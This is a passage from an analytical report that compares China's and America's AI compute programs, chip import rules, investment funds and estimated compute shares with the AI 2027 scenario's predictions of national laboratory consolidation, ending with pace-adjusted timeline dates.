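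The number of Chinese models is nonetheless shrinking. Graylin recalls more than 100 on display at the 2025 conference and far fewer a year later. He attributes the decline mainly to economic pressure, including weak domestic revenue from chatbots, so it shouldn't count as state consolidation.

### Scoring AI Plus

| Measure | Who pays | Who owns | Who decides | Pooling | Restrictions | Stage | Position |
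|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus as a whole | Governments, state firms and private companies | State and private users and developers | Each agency or company, following state priorities | Public datasets and shared computing | Content and security rules | Ordered, partly operating | Facilitation and purchase |
| Frontier part of AI Plus | Companies, with subsidies | Mostly private companies | Companies | Voluntary open release | Content rules | Ordered, partly operating | Facilitation |
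| State stake in DeepSeek | State investor, amount not known | Private and state shareholders | Not known | None reported | Not known | Reported, terms not public | Too early to score |
| Limits on foreign access to models | Not stated | Companies | Government and companies, if adopted | None | Limits on release abroad | Under discussion | Joint direction, if adopted |

Facilitation is an imperfect label for the frontier part of the policy, because Chinese governments subsidize AI companies as well as removing obstacles. Purchase would fit less well, because a city that rewards a company for publishing a model doesn't receive a product made to its specifications. Cities such as Hangzhou and Shanghai also bid against each other for AI startups, so the subsidies help keep rival laboratories separate.

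## China's state computing programs and chip policy

The Chinese state controls the supply of computing power more directly than it controls the adoption of AI. It chooses where data centers cluster, owns the telecom companies that run many of them, and decides which foreign chips may enter the country. In *AI 2027*, the state uses this kind of control to send most new chips to a single site. The real programs would match the scenario only if they also gathered chips for one laboratory.

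### Eight hubs and a national network

Eastern Data, Western Computing is a program to move data processing from China's crowded coast to inland regions with cheap power. In early 2022 the authorities approved eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters, according to China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022). Four hubs are in regions with large cities: Beijing and Tianjin, the Yangtze River Delta, the Hong Kong and Guangdong area, and Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia.

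A hub is a planning designation, and companies and local governments build the data centers. Langfang, a city about an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centers, serving Huawei, the retailer JD.com and others, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia and invested over 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) there. Green electricity in the region costs about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour.

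The central government now wants to link these data centers. The industry ministry's 2025 plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, describes the effort as market-led and government-promoted. It set deadlines of 2026 for connecting leading providers' public computing resources and 2028 for connecting most public computing nationwide. In April 2026 the leadership made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity. In November three agencies published a roadmap to 2030, summarized in Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026). The agencies plan to support providers that build clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips and to create one national platform that monitors and schedules computing.

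A test version of that platform runs at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. It shows the capacity of the ten clusters and some other regions in real time, according to the Hunan Provincial Government. A national service platform is a marketplace where over 200 providers offer more than 2,000 computing products to over 10,000 business users. It only lets buyers find and rent computing from many separate owners, though China Daily describes its purpose as pooling the nation's computing resources centrally.

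The largest sum linked to the network, $295 billion, is unofficial. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that agencies were drafting a five-year plan financed mainly with sovereign debt and state investment funds. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers, and local suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, noted that neither the planning agency nor the finance ministry had announced such a program, so it hadn't reached even the "announced" stage.

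If Beijing does spend $295 billion, it will average $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of the $725 billion that the largest American technology companies planned for 2026. The gap in construction would be smaller, because data centers cost less to build in China and the Chinese figure excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

### What telecom companies, cities and provinces pay for

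The state telecom companies invest from their own budgets. Huanqiu's *互联互通推动算力随需获取* reports that China Unicom expected to invest about 55 billion yuan across its whole business in 2025 and to increase its investment in computing by 28 percent. In Hubei province, China Mobile's branch has 27 city-level data centers. People's Daily (2026) reports that the branch also takes in idle capacity from other owners and offers computing to AI start-ups. A hospital in the province uses the network to analyze CT scans. These services are commercial and are also open to competing laboratories.

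Cities usually issue the computing vouchers, which cover part of a local company's data center bill. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers and another 20 million for vouchers that pay for AI models, according to 廉 (2026). At October 2026 prices on China's unofficial market, 50 million yuan would buy about eight servers with a total of 64 Nvidia H200 chips. Vouchers help small companies experiment, but they can't pay for a frontier training run.

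In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Data centers with foreign chips didn't qualify. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so the discount offsets a cost of the government's chip policy. The companies that stood to benefit included ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which compete with one another.

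### The investment funds

| Fund | Who provides the money | Committed or planned | Known to be spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third chip fund (2024) | Central government and state banks | 344 billion yuan | No public total |
| National AI fund (2025) | Mainly the third chip fund | 60 billion yuan | No public total |
| Venture guidance fund (2025) | Central government, with local and private partners | 1 trillion yuan | No public total |
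| Hohhot technology fund | City | 3 billion yuan | No public total |
| Jiujiang guidance fund | City | 2 billion yuan | 1.085 billion yuan |

The headline amounts overstate the size of the national funds. The third chip fund's 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion when it was founded) is registered capital, and its state-bank shareholders have up to ten years to pay their part. Because the chip fund is the main backer of the national AI fund, adding the two together counts some of the same money twice. The venture guidance fund's trillion yuan is a 20-year target that includes private money the government still has to attract.

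The funds' purposes also limit what they can do for frontier AI. The chip fund invests in the semiconductor industry. The venture guidance fund backs young companies valued at no more than 500 million yuan and invests at most 50 million yuan at a time, so it can't finance a frontier laboratory. The AI fund could, but its total of 60 billion yuan is less than Tencent's capital spending in 2025, which China Securities Journal (2026) puts at 79.2 billion yuan.

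Figures for money paid out are rare, but 张 and 徐 (2026) report that the fund of Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, has paid out 1.085 billion yuan, with priority for power and computing infrastructure. The city also subsidizes computing and rewards companies for their electricity use.

### How the chip rules changed

In April 2025 Washington banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In July it promised to license the H20 again, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, especially for government work. According to an article reposted by SoylentNews, Beijing also stopped China's biggest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip made for China, claiming that domestic chips were now as capable.

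Reuters reported in November 2025 that a stricter rule now required new data centers built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The rule didn't cover privately funded data centers.

Chinese officials changed course several times in January 2026, the month after President Trump agreed to H200 sales. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that they first told companies to pause purchases while considering whether to require every H200 buyer to buy domestic chips too. A week later, they reportedly said they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research laboratories. The military, government agencies and state-owned companies would remain excluded.

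By May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The companies pulled back from buying them after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for running finished models.

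Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s in August, but accounts of the conditions differ. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reports that the companies could use the chips only in Hong Kong, which is outside China's customs border. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes a looser arrangement in which each company's American allowance had grown to about 100,000 chips, with most required to stay outside the mainland.

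The partial reopening had changed little by November. Several internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but another 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker graphics cards that comply with American rules. If Beijing lets these cards in, they could add more computing power than the permitted H200s.

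Enforcement looks uneven. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, according to procurement records cited in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The purchase arguably broke Beijing's reported ban on military buyers, but the exception for university laboratories might have covered it.

### Whether Beijing steers chips to one laboratory

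No reported directive assigns chips to a single laboratory. The July permissions and August deliveries went to companies that compete with one another. The rules favor Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei over Nvidia, whereas the Centralized Development Zone required the government to choose which users would get chips.

Beijing could still use the import permits to make that choice. An H200 has roughly the same peak speed as an H100, so the stock in Hong Kong amounts to about 600,000 H100e. If Beijing let one laboratory put all of it at one site, that site would have about 30 percent of the computing power that the fictional zone has in February 2027. This could be a quick way to begin a merger, and an outside observer would probably notice it.

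The largest reported site for a Chinese model developer belongs to a single company, Zhipu. BGR reports that the 1-gigawatt data center has opened, with several clusters of 10,000 Chinese chips each. Its rated power is half of what the zone draws in February 2027, but its installed chips may use much less. Nothing in BGR's report suggests that other laboratories gave up chips for it.

The laboratories' own statements are also evidence against a secret allocation of chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that China's leading developers have repeatedly named limited compute as a core constraint. A laboratory receiving most of the country's new chips would have less reason to complain of a shortage.

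### Idle capacity and the attempts to use it

Many local governments built AI data centers in 2023 and 2024 before they had found customers. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of the newly built capacity was unused. That July, Reuters reported utilization of about 20 to 30 percent at data centers in western China, citing people familiar with them. Neither figure comes from a national survey.

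The evidence from 2026 is more favorable but comes from an interested party. *织就算力一张网* (2026) describes the scattered local facilities as "computing islands" and quotes Cao Zhiguang, an executive at a subsidiary of the server maker Sugon. He said moving work between centers and away from busy hours had raised utilization across the national supercomputing network from under 50 percent to full load. The subsidiary is involved in the network's main site in Zhengzhou. A large network is also unlikely to stay fully loaded all the time.

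Demand has also grown so quickly that the 2025 figures are an unreliable guide to late 2026. Chinese users' daily token consumption passed 140 trillion in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level two years earlier. Officials put China's AI computing capacity at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and at 2,592 exaflops nine months later, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). These totals measure what the installed chips could do if they were never idle.

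In October 2026 President Xi visited the Inner Mongolian hub of Ulanqab and warned against disorderly expansion. On the same day the Party journal Qiushi published an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie, who wrote that China needed to make better use of the computing capacity in its western regions. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* translates the article.

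Meanwhile, large companies can't get enough computing power. Tencent executive Tang Daosheng told China Securities Journal that the company had always been somewhat short of it. Tencent's 2025 capital spending fell below its target mainly because it couldn't buy enough AI chips. This shortage can exist while other chips sit idle, because a company that needs 10,000 fast chips in one building gains little from 500 older ones in each of 20 cities.

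### Why linked data centers are not one training site

For most users, the network sends each job to one suitable data center rather than combining several. A China Mobile product manager told People's Daily that the choice depends on how urgent a task is, what it may cost and which type of chip it needs. This works well for analyzing a CT scan or forecasting the weather. But training a frontier model is a single job that can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and those chips must exchange results constantly.

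The simplest way to split training among groups of chips is for each group to hold a copy of the model and train it on different examples. After every step, the groups average their corrections, and each must wait for the average before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 2 terabytes. The network links planned in the November roadmap carry up to 800 gigabits a second, so one link at full speed would need 20 seconds to send the set. If the calculation for each step also takes 20 seconds and the chips wait for the transfer, they are idle half the time. Inside a single data center, thousands of short links split the transfer.

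Engineers can reduce the delay by compressing the corrections, exchanging them less often, or sending them while the chips work on something else. Liu reports Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. If that holds for frontier models, distance is a much weaker barrier to pooling than it seems. However, a test on a good connection is easier than months of training across dozens of sites on ordinary ones. Liu also warns that transmission efficiency on a traditional network falls by half when more than 0.5 percent of data packets are lost, and almost to zero when losses exceed 1 percent.

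Mixing faster and slower chips can also waste computing time. If each training step is divided equally among the chips, and half of them take 10 seconds while the other half take 20, the faster chips spend half their time waiting. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but they must also adapt the training software to each maker's chips and check that the results agree. Kong and Li name mixed hardware and fragmented software interfaces as weaknesses that make Chinese AI systems expensive to move between platforms. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, likewise finds that mixed hardware across regions and slow networks increasingly hold the industry back.

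China's national computing capacity should therefore not be treated as one project's when estimating the leading project's share. According to 24 Chasa, China has 52 AI computing centers with more than 10,000 chips each, which together hold at least 520,000 chips. But a center with 10,000 chips as fast as an H100 would have only 0.5% of the computing power of the fictional zone in February 2027.

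The network could still help a private laboratory train a model across more than one site. Fang Lei told China Securities Journal that a model developer could rent capacity from the computing provider Jiuzhang and a competitor, and use both over a fast private connection. He wants users to decide how to combine the capacity because they care most about cost. Under this arrangement, the state would build the connections and each laboratory would assemble its own cluster.

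### Scoring the computing programs

| Measure | Who pays | Who owns | Who decides | Pooling | Restrictions | Stage | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hubs | Companies, telecoms and local governments | The same mix | Owners, within state planning | None | Ordinary law | Operating | Facilitation |
| National network | State telecoms and other providers, central share unconfirmed | Many separate providers | Providers and users, with central monitoring | Rentable capacity | Not stated | Ordered, partly operating | Facilitation |
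| Vouchers and power discounts | Cities and provinces | Companies | Companies | None | Chinese chips required for the discounts | Operating | Facilitation |
| National funds | Central government, state banks and partners | Companies, with state shareholders | Companies and fund managers | Capital only | Not stated | Funded | Mostly outside frontier AI |
| Chinese chips in state-funded data centers | State and partners | State and companies | Government on chips, operators on use | None | No foreign AI chips | Ordered | Mostly outside frontier AI |
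| H200 import permits | Companies | Companies | Officials on chip numbers, companies on models | None | Limits on buyers and use | Operating | Joint direction, weakly |

The import permits are the hardest policy to score. They fit joint direction because officials reportedly decide which companies get the scarce imported chips, how many, and whether for training or for running models. Those decisions affect whose work comes first, which is part of the definition of joint direction. A scorer could instead treat the permits as ordinary trade licenses and choose facilitation, since each laboratory still decides what to train. The joint direction score applies only to imported chips and would rise to consolidation if the permits required rivals to hand their chips to a shared project.

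### Where China is more centralized than the United States

China's government has more influence over funding than the U.S. government does. State telecom companies build and own computing centers, and national and local funds invest in the industry. In the United States, private companies and their investors pay for nearly all of the commercial buildout. The difference would grow if Beijing adopted the $295 billion plan, because the state would borrow for data centers on a large scale, while Washington has so far refused to guarantee borrowing on that scale.

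Chinese governments also have more control over electricity for data centers than the US government does. They can decide which chips qualify for an electricity discount, and Bloomberg's sources say Beijing plans to integrate the power grid with the computing network, which could raise the total investment to at least $735 billion. The US government can lease land and speed up federal permits, but states and utilities control much of the power supply.

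The American and Chinese governments differ most in their chip rules. The US limits which chips foreign companies can buy but lets American labs choose freely among Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. China influences which chips its own leading companies may buy, even when the companies want them and the US has approved the sale.

China's frontier AI development, the area that matters most to the scenarios, is no more centralized than that of the United States. Its laboratories still compete with one another, and so do its local governments. Chongqing wants to be able to schedule 100,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2027, about 4 percent of the national total in September 2026. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) supports companies that join "on market terms" in building a computing base for the city in Xinjiang, including a cluster of more than 10,000 chips. Hohhot,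 Jiujiang and Lichuan, a small mountain city with cheap hydropower, also have computing projects. Beijing encouraged much of this construction and now has to connect data centers whose owners have their own customers and plans.

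## Who holds the computing power

If either government had merged its country's AI laboratories, one project would be using a much larger share of the country's chips than before, whatever official documents called the arrangement. Nobody publishes that share, so analysts have to estimate it from chip sales, customs records, satellite images and the laboratories' own statements about electricity, all of which are incomplete.

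### The 2025 baseline

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They searched company announcements, the web and the Top500 list for each system's chips, owner, location and start date. Each system had to be on a single campus and, when it started up, have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time.

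By March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance in the dataset and China had 15 percent. Companies' share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 percent. At the start of 2019 the most powerful machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer chips and over 50 times the performance, so a government that wanted the best AI hardware had to go to a company.

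The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Pilz's team thinks the countries' shares are broadly representative, but they would be wrong if owners in one country were more secretive. If the dataset included 7.5 percent of China's computing power and 15 percent of everyone else's, China's true share would be about 26 percent instead of the 15 percent in the dataset. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use similar data from Epoch AI, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds for this reason.

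### How much compute China has

Chip sales give a fuller count, because manufacturers report revenue even when buyers don't disclose their data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) breaks down recent chip sales by buyer. At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. The five largest American owners, xAI and the Chinese companies together owned about 80 percent. The remaining fifth includes smaller cloud companies and all other buyers, so governments outside China owned much less than a fifth.

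The Chinese figure excluded smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, which is generally legal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count everything Chinese users can reach:

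| What counts as Chinese at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of chips sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips (Epoch AI) | About 1.1 million | Just over 5 percent |
| The same, plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | About 1.8 million | 9 percent |
| Legal, smuggled and all domestic chips (ChinaTalk) | About 1.8 million | 9 percent |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | 14 percent |

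Two other methods give similar results. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backward from the compute needed to train and run China's models and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. The rented chips are the least certain part of that total. ChinaTalk estimates them at about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and the American cloud companies wouldn't say how much they rent to Chinese firms.

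Estimates of China's computing power also depend on the unit. By ChinaTalk's count, China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which add only 224,000 H100e because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has plenty of fast memory and may outperform the H100 at serving finished models. Counting each H20 as one H100 for that purpose would raise the compute inside China from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million H100e, though the lower figure is fairer for training.

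*AI 2027* gives China 3 million H100e in mid-2026, about 12 percent of a world total of 25 million. Comparing this with reality requires projecting the figures for the end of 2025 forward six months. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth for the year, which would put the stock at about 34 million by midyear. More recent sales data from Epoch AI imply a slightly lower figure. China's official computing total, mentioned in the previous section, rose by 63 percent in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the chips inside China would have reached 2.5 million H100e by midyear, or about 7 percent of the world total. If rented chips grew as fast as the world's stock, including them would raise China's share to 12 or 13 percent.

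China's official total for AI computing power is an unreliable basis for an estimate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives it as 788 exaflops of 16-bit arithmetic in June 2025, or about 790,000 H100e. By December it had doubled to 1,590 exaflops. The market research firm IDC had projected only 1,037, so officials may have widened what they count. Still, if the December figure also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which is close to the chip counts.

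The scenario's 12 percent was therefore about right for the compute China can use. Dean meant it roughly that way, since his estimate of Chinese use for 2024 included half of the chips owned in "the rest of the world", many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. But the lower share matters more for a merger. Beijing can order chips moved from Hangzhou to a nuclear plant on the coast, but not chips that Oracle owns in Malaysia. The kind of order the scenario describes probably wouldn't have covered about two-fifths of the compute available to Chinese companies in mid-2026.

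### The largest American project

For the United States, the leading-project share takes four steps:

1. **World compute.** About 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips.
2. **American compute.** Customs data place 72 percent of it in the United States, which is 8.6 to 11.5 million H100e. Counting by the owner's nationality gives about the same share.
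3. **The largest project.** OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI. That is 15 to 20 percent of American compute, or 11 to 25 percent if every input is at its extreme.
4. **Growth in 2026.** Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple during the year while the world's tripled. OpenAI's share would then grow by a third, to 20 to 27 percent by the end of 2026, with extremes of 14 and 34 percent.

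The last step relies on third-party forecasts from May that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Anthropic may have overtaken OpenAI since then. That would change which project leads, but it probably wouldn't change the leader's share much, because the two would be nearly the same size.

In *AI 2027*, the leading American project has 29 percent of the country's compute in August 2027. OpenAI could reach that level on schedule just by continuing to rent data centers. In the scenario's supplement, Dean forecast a rise from 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2024 to 20 percent three years later, which would have given OpenAI about 8 percent at the end of 2025. It had about 9 percent of all chips sold, or 11 to 15 percent of those running. American compute has therefore become concentrated slightly faster than Dean predicted, because of commercial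 contracts.

### Owners and users

This result depends on counting chips by who uses them. The table gives each company's share of American compute at the end of 2025, assuming 11.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were running in the country.

| Company | Chips it owns | Chips its AI laboratory uses |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 35 percent | 14 percent |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 15 percent |
| Meta | About 15 percent | 9 percent |
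| Anthropic | Almost none | 10 percent |
| xAI | 5 percent | 5 percent |

When computing power is counted by owner, Google has the largest share of any US AI company, at 35 percent, and OpenAI has close to zero. Google's share is already larger than the one the scenario gives OpenBrain in August 2027, but this does not show that the US has centralized faster than the scenario assumed. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and its laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses well under half of what Google owns.

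Even when compute is counted by user, OpenAI's share depends on which uses are included. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and the rest to serving customers, so counting only research and training would cut its share from 15 to about 8 percent. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, and including those would raise the share from 15 to about 19 percent. The 15 percent figure best matches the scenario, which counts all the compute OpenBrain uses, whether for research or for customers.

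Rental contracts can also make historical data misleading. Epoch AI's table of sites that set records for computing capacity lists Anthropic as the user of xAI's Colossus 1 even for dates in 2024 and early 2025, long before Anthropic rented the site. Anyone who used the table to trace a laboratory's growth would credit Anthropic with chips that xAI was using at the time.

### The largest Chinese project

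Epoch AI's estimates by user cover five American developers and no Chinese ones, so any figure for the share of China's compute used by its leading project rests mostly on assumptions. Dean assumed that in late 2024 about 20 percent of the compute China used went to developing AGI, across all of its companies. In the United States, OpenAI has 28 percent of the combined compute of the five largest laboratories. If China's leading laboratory has a similar share of the compute used there to develop AGI, it uses about 6 percent of the country's compute. If AGI work has since grown to half of all Chinese AI computing, the figure is 14 percent.

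The true share could be well outside this range. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim that the delivery company Meituan trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If those chips match Huawei's 910C, they amount to about 38,000 H100e, or 1 percent of the roughly 4.3 million available to Chinese users in mid-2026. China's leading laboratory presumably has more. At the other extreme, a single company might use half the chips rented abroad and a fifth of those in China, giving it about a third of the total. ByteDance is the obvious candidate because Oracle has a very large cluster for it in Malaysia.

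The estimated share of China's compute held by its largest project is 6 to 14 percent, with extremes of 1 and 33. This is far below the "almost 50 percent" that *AI 2027* gives the DeepCent-led collective in mid-2026. A laboratory with half of the chips inside China would have had about 1.25 million H100e, slightly more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. China's largest project probably has a smaller share of its country's compute than America's largest project has, although the extremes of the two estimates overlap. In the scenario, the Chinese project has the larger share.

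The 50 percent figure is a poor test by itself, however. By Dean's numbers, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned 9 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2024, when China as a whole was using 14 percent. Together, the four rivals therefore had nearly two-thirds of Chinese compute, which put them above the threshold before the scenario was written, without any collective. Evidence that they share chips or research would help show that they had formed one, but no such evidence is public.

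### The largest single sites

A secure national project would probably need one very large data center, as the fictional Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) does, and that would be harder to hide than a contract. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first by electrical capacity. The total power figures below use Epoch AI's standard ratios of total to IT power, except for Abilene, which has its own figure.

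| Site | IT power | Total power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW | Less than Colossus 2 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1.3 GW | About 1.2 million H100e |
| Stargate, Abilene | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | About 1 million H100e |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 0.2 GW | 81,000 H100e |
| CDZ in *AI 2027*, February 2027 | – | 2 GW | 2 million H100e |

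The three American sites each have about 60 percent of the power that the scenario gives the CDZ three months later. Colossus 2 may be the first to reach 2 gigawatts, and should have 1,531 megawatts of IT power when it is finished in 2027. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could easily be smaller than Colossus 2.

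Horinger has about an eighth of the CDZ's power but only 4 percent of its compute. It uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 0.8 at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips do much less arithmetic for the same electricity. A site filled with these chips would need over 4 gigawatts of IT power to match the compute the scenario assigns to a 2-gigawatt zone. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will have 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

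Horinger may not be China's largest site, because Zhipu has reportedly opened a 1-gigawatt data center. If that rating refers to IT power and Zhipu filled the site with equally efficient chips, it would hold almost 500,000 H100e. That would be a quarter of the CDZ's compute and about 11 percent of the compute available to Chinese users in mid-2026, which is within the estimated range for China's leading project. But the reported clusters of 10,000 chips suggest that Zhipu has installed only a small part of this so far.

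### What could be missing

**Undisclosed sites.** Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, mostly in the United States, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Smaller sites are easy to miss, but a Chinese site as large as the CDZ would be difficult to miss because it would need a huge power supply and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A project spread over twenty ordinary-looking buildings would be much easier to hide, though training a model across them would be harder.

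**Smuggled chips** leave the most room for a secret Chinese project. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggling accounts for most of the compute in China, and a single laboratory that received all of it would have passed the scenario's 50 percent. The range is wide because investigators may have detected as little as a tenth of the trade or as much as four-fifths. In 2024 reporters found dozens of sellers, one of whom described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, which suggests that there were many buyers. But the largest alleged scheme, involving servers made by the American company Supermicro, diverted about 141,000 H100e, and its final customers are not publicly known.

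**Classified systems.** Governments buy chips from the same manufacturers as everyone else, so a secret American cluster should be in the sales totals, under "Other" in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But the estimate for that category is too imprecise to reveal one. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an accounting error that had inflated it by about 1 million H100 equivalents. A hidden project of that size would have a twelfth to an eighth of American compute at the end of 2025, less than OpenAI had. In China it would have more than half of the chips in the country. It could therefore overturn the result for China, though it would hardly affect the American one. A secret Chinese project that relied on domestic chips would be limited by Huawei's output, which Epoch AI expects to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026.

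**Time lags.** The ownership data end in December 2025, and Epoch AI did not publish its estimates of laboratory use for that month until September 2026. Satellite images are more recent but intermittent. At Horinger, a crane still stood over one building on March 5, 2026, and the building was running by May 12, so its 22,000 H100 equivalents came online between those dates. The latest detailed image is from August. Customs records also take time to appear, and traders can falsify them. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

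If Beijing had ordered its laboratories in October 2026 to pool their chips, these figures would probably not have shown it by the end of the year. Changes in the companies' behavior, such as no longer competing for chips or canceling their separate leases abroad, might have revealed it sooner.

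## Matching the dates and adjusting a timeline forecast

By December 2026 there was no public sign that China had begun to merge its AI laboratories, a step that *AI 2027* places in mid-2026. The United States hadn't merged its laboratories either, but in the scenario the White House doesn't prepare for this until August 2027. AI progress has also been slower than the scenario assumed, so some steps that look late may not be due yet. Whether a missing event counts against the scenario depends on when it was due and whether the events that cause it in the story have happened. A separate calculation shows how far a merger would move the date of AGI.

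### How fast the scenario's clock is running

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, compares the speed of real AI progress with the speed in the story. Its first grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100 percent means on schedule and 50 percent means half as fast. For example, leading AI companies in the story reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so its pace was roughly a third of the scenario's. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

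Overall, the group put progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 in total, wouldn't dominate. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, and lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used about 75 percent in his own forecast. The increase doesn't prove that progress sped up, because the group also changed what it counted, including by dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been far too optimistic. The group had published no newer grading by late November.

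### Pace-adjusted dates

A pace-adjusted date is when a scenario event would be due if the scenario ran at the observed pace of AI progress. The calculation starts in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out. *AI 2027* has the Chinese government order its companies to share research in "mid-2026", which is 15 months later if it means July. At a pace of 75 percent, those 15 months become 20 (15 ÷ 0.75), so the order is due in December 2026. The table applies the same calculation to the main government steps, rounded to the nearest month.

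| Step in *AI 2027* | Scenario date | Due at 90 percent | Due at 75 percent | Due at 65 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China orders AI companies to share research | July 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 | March 2027 |
| Chinese companies share models and data centers | December 2026 | February 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 |
| OpenBrain's staff need security clearances | May 2027 | August 2027 | January 2028 | June 2028 |
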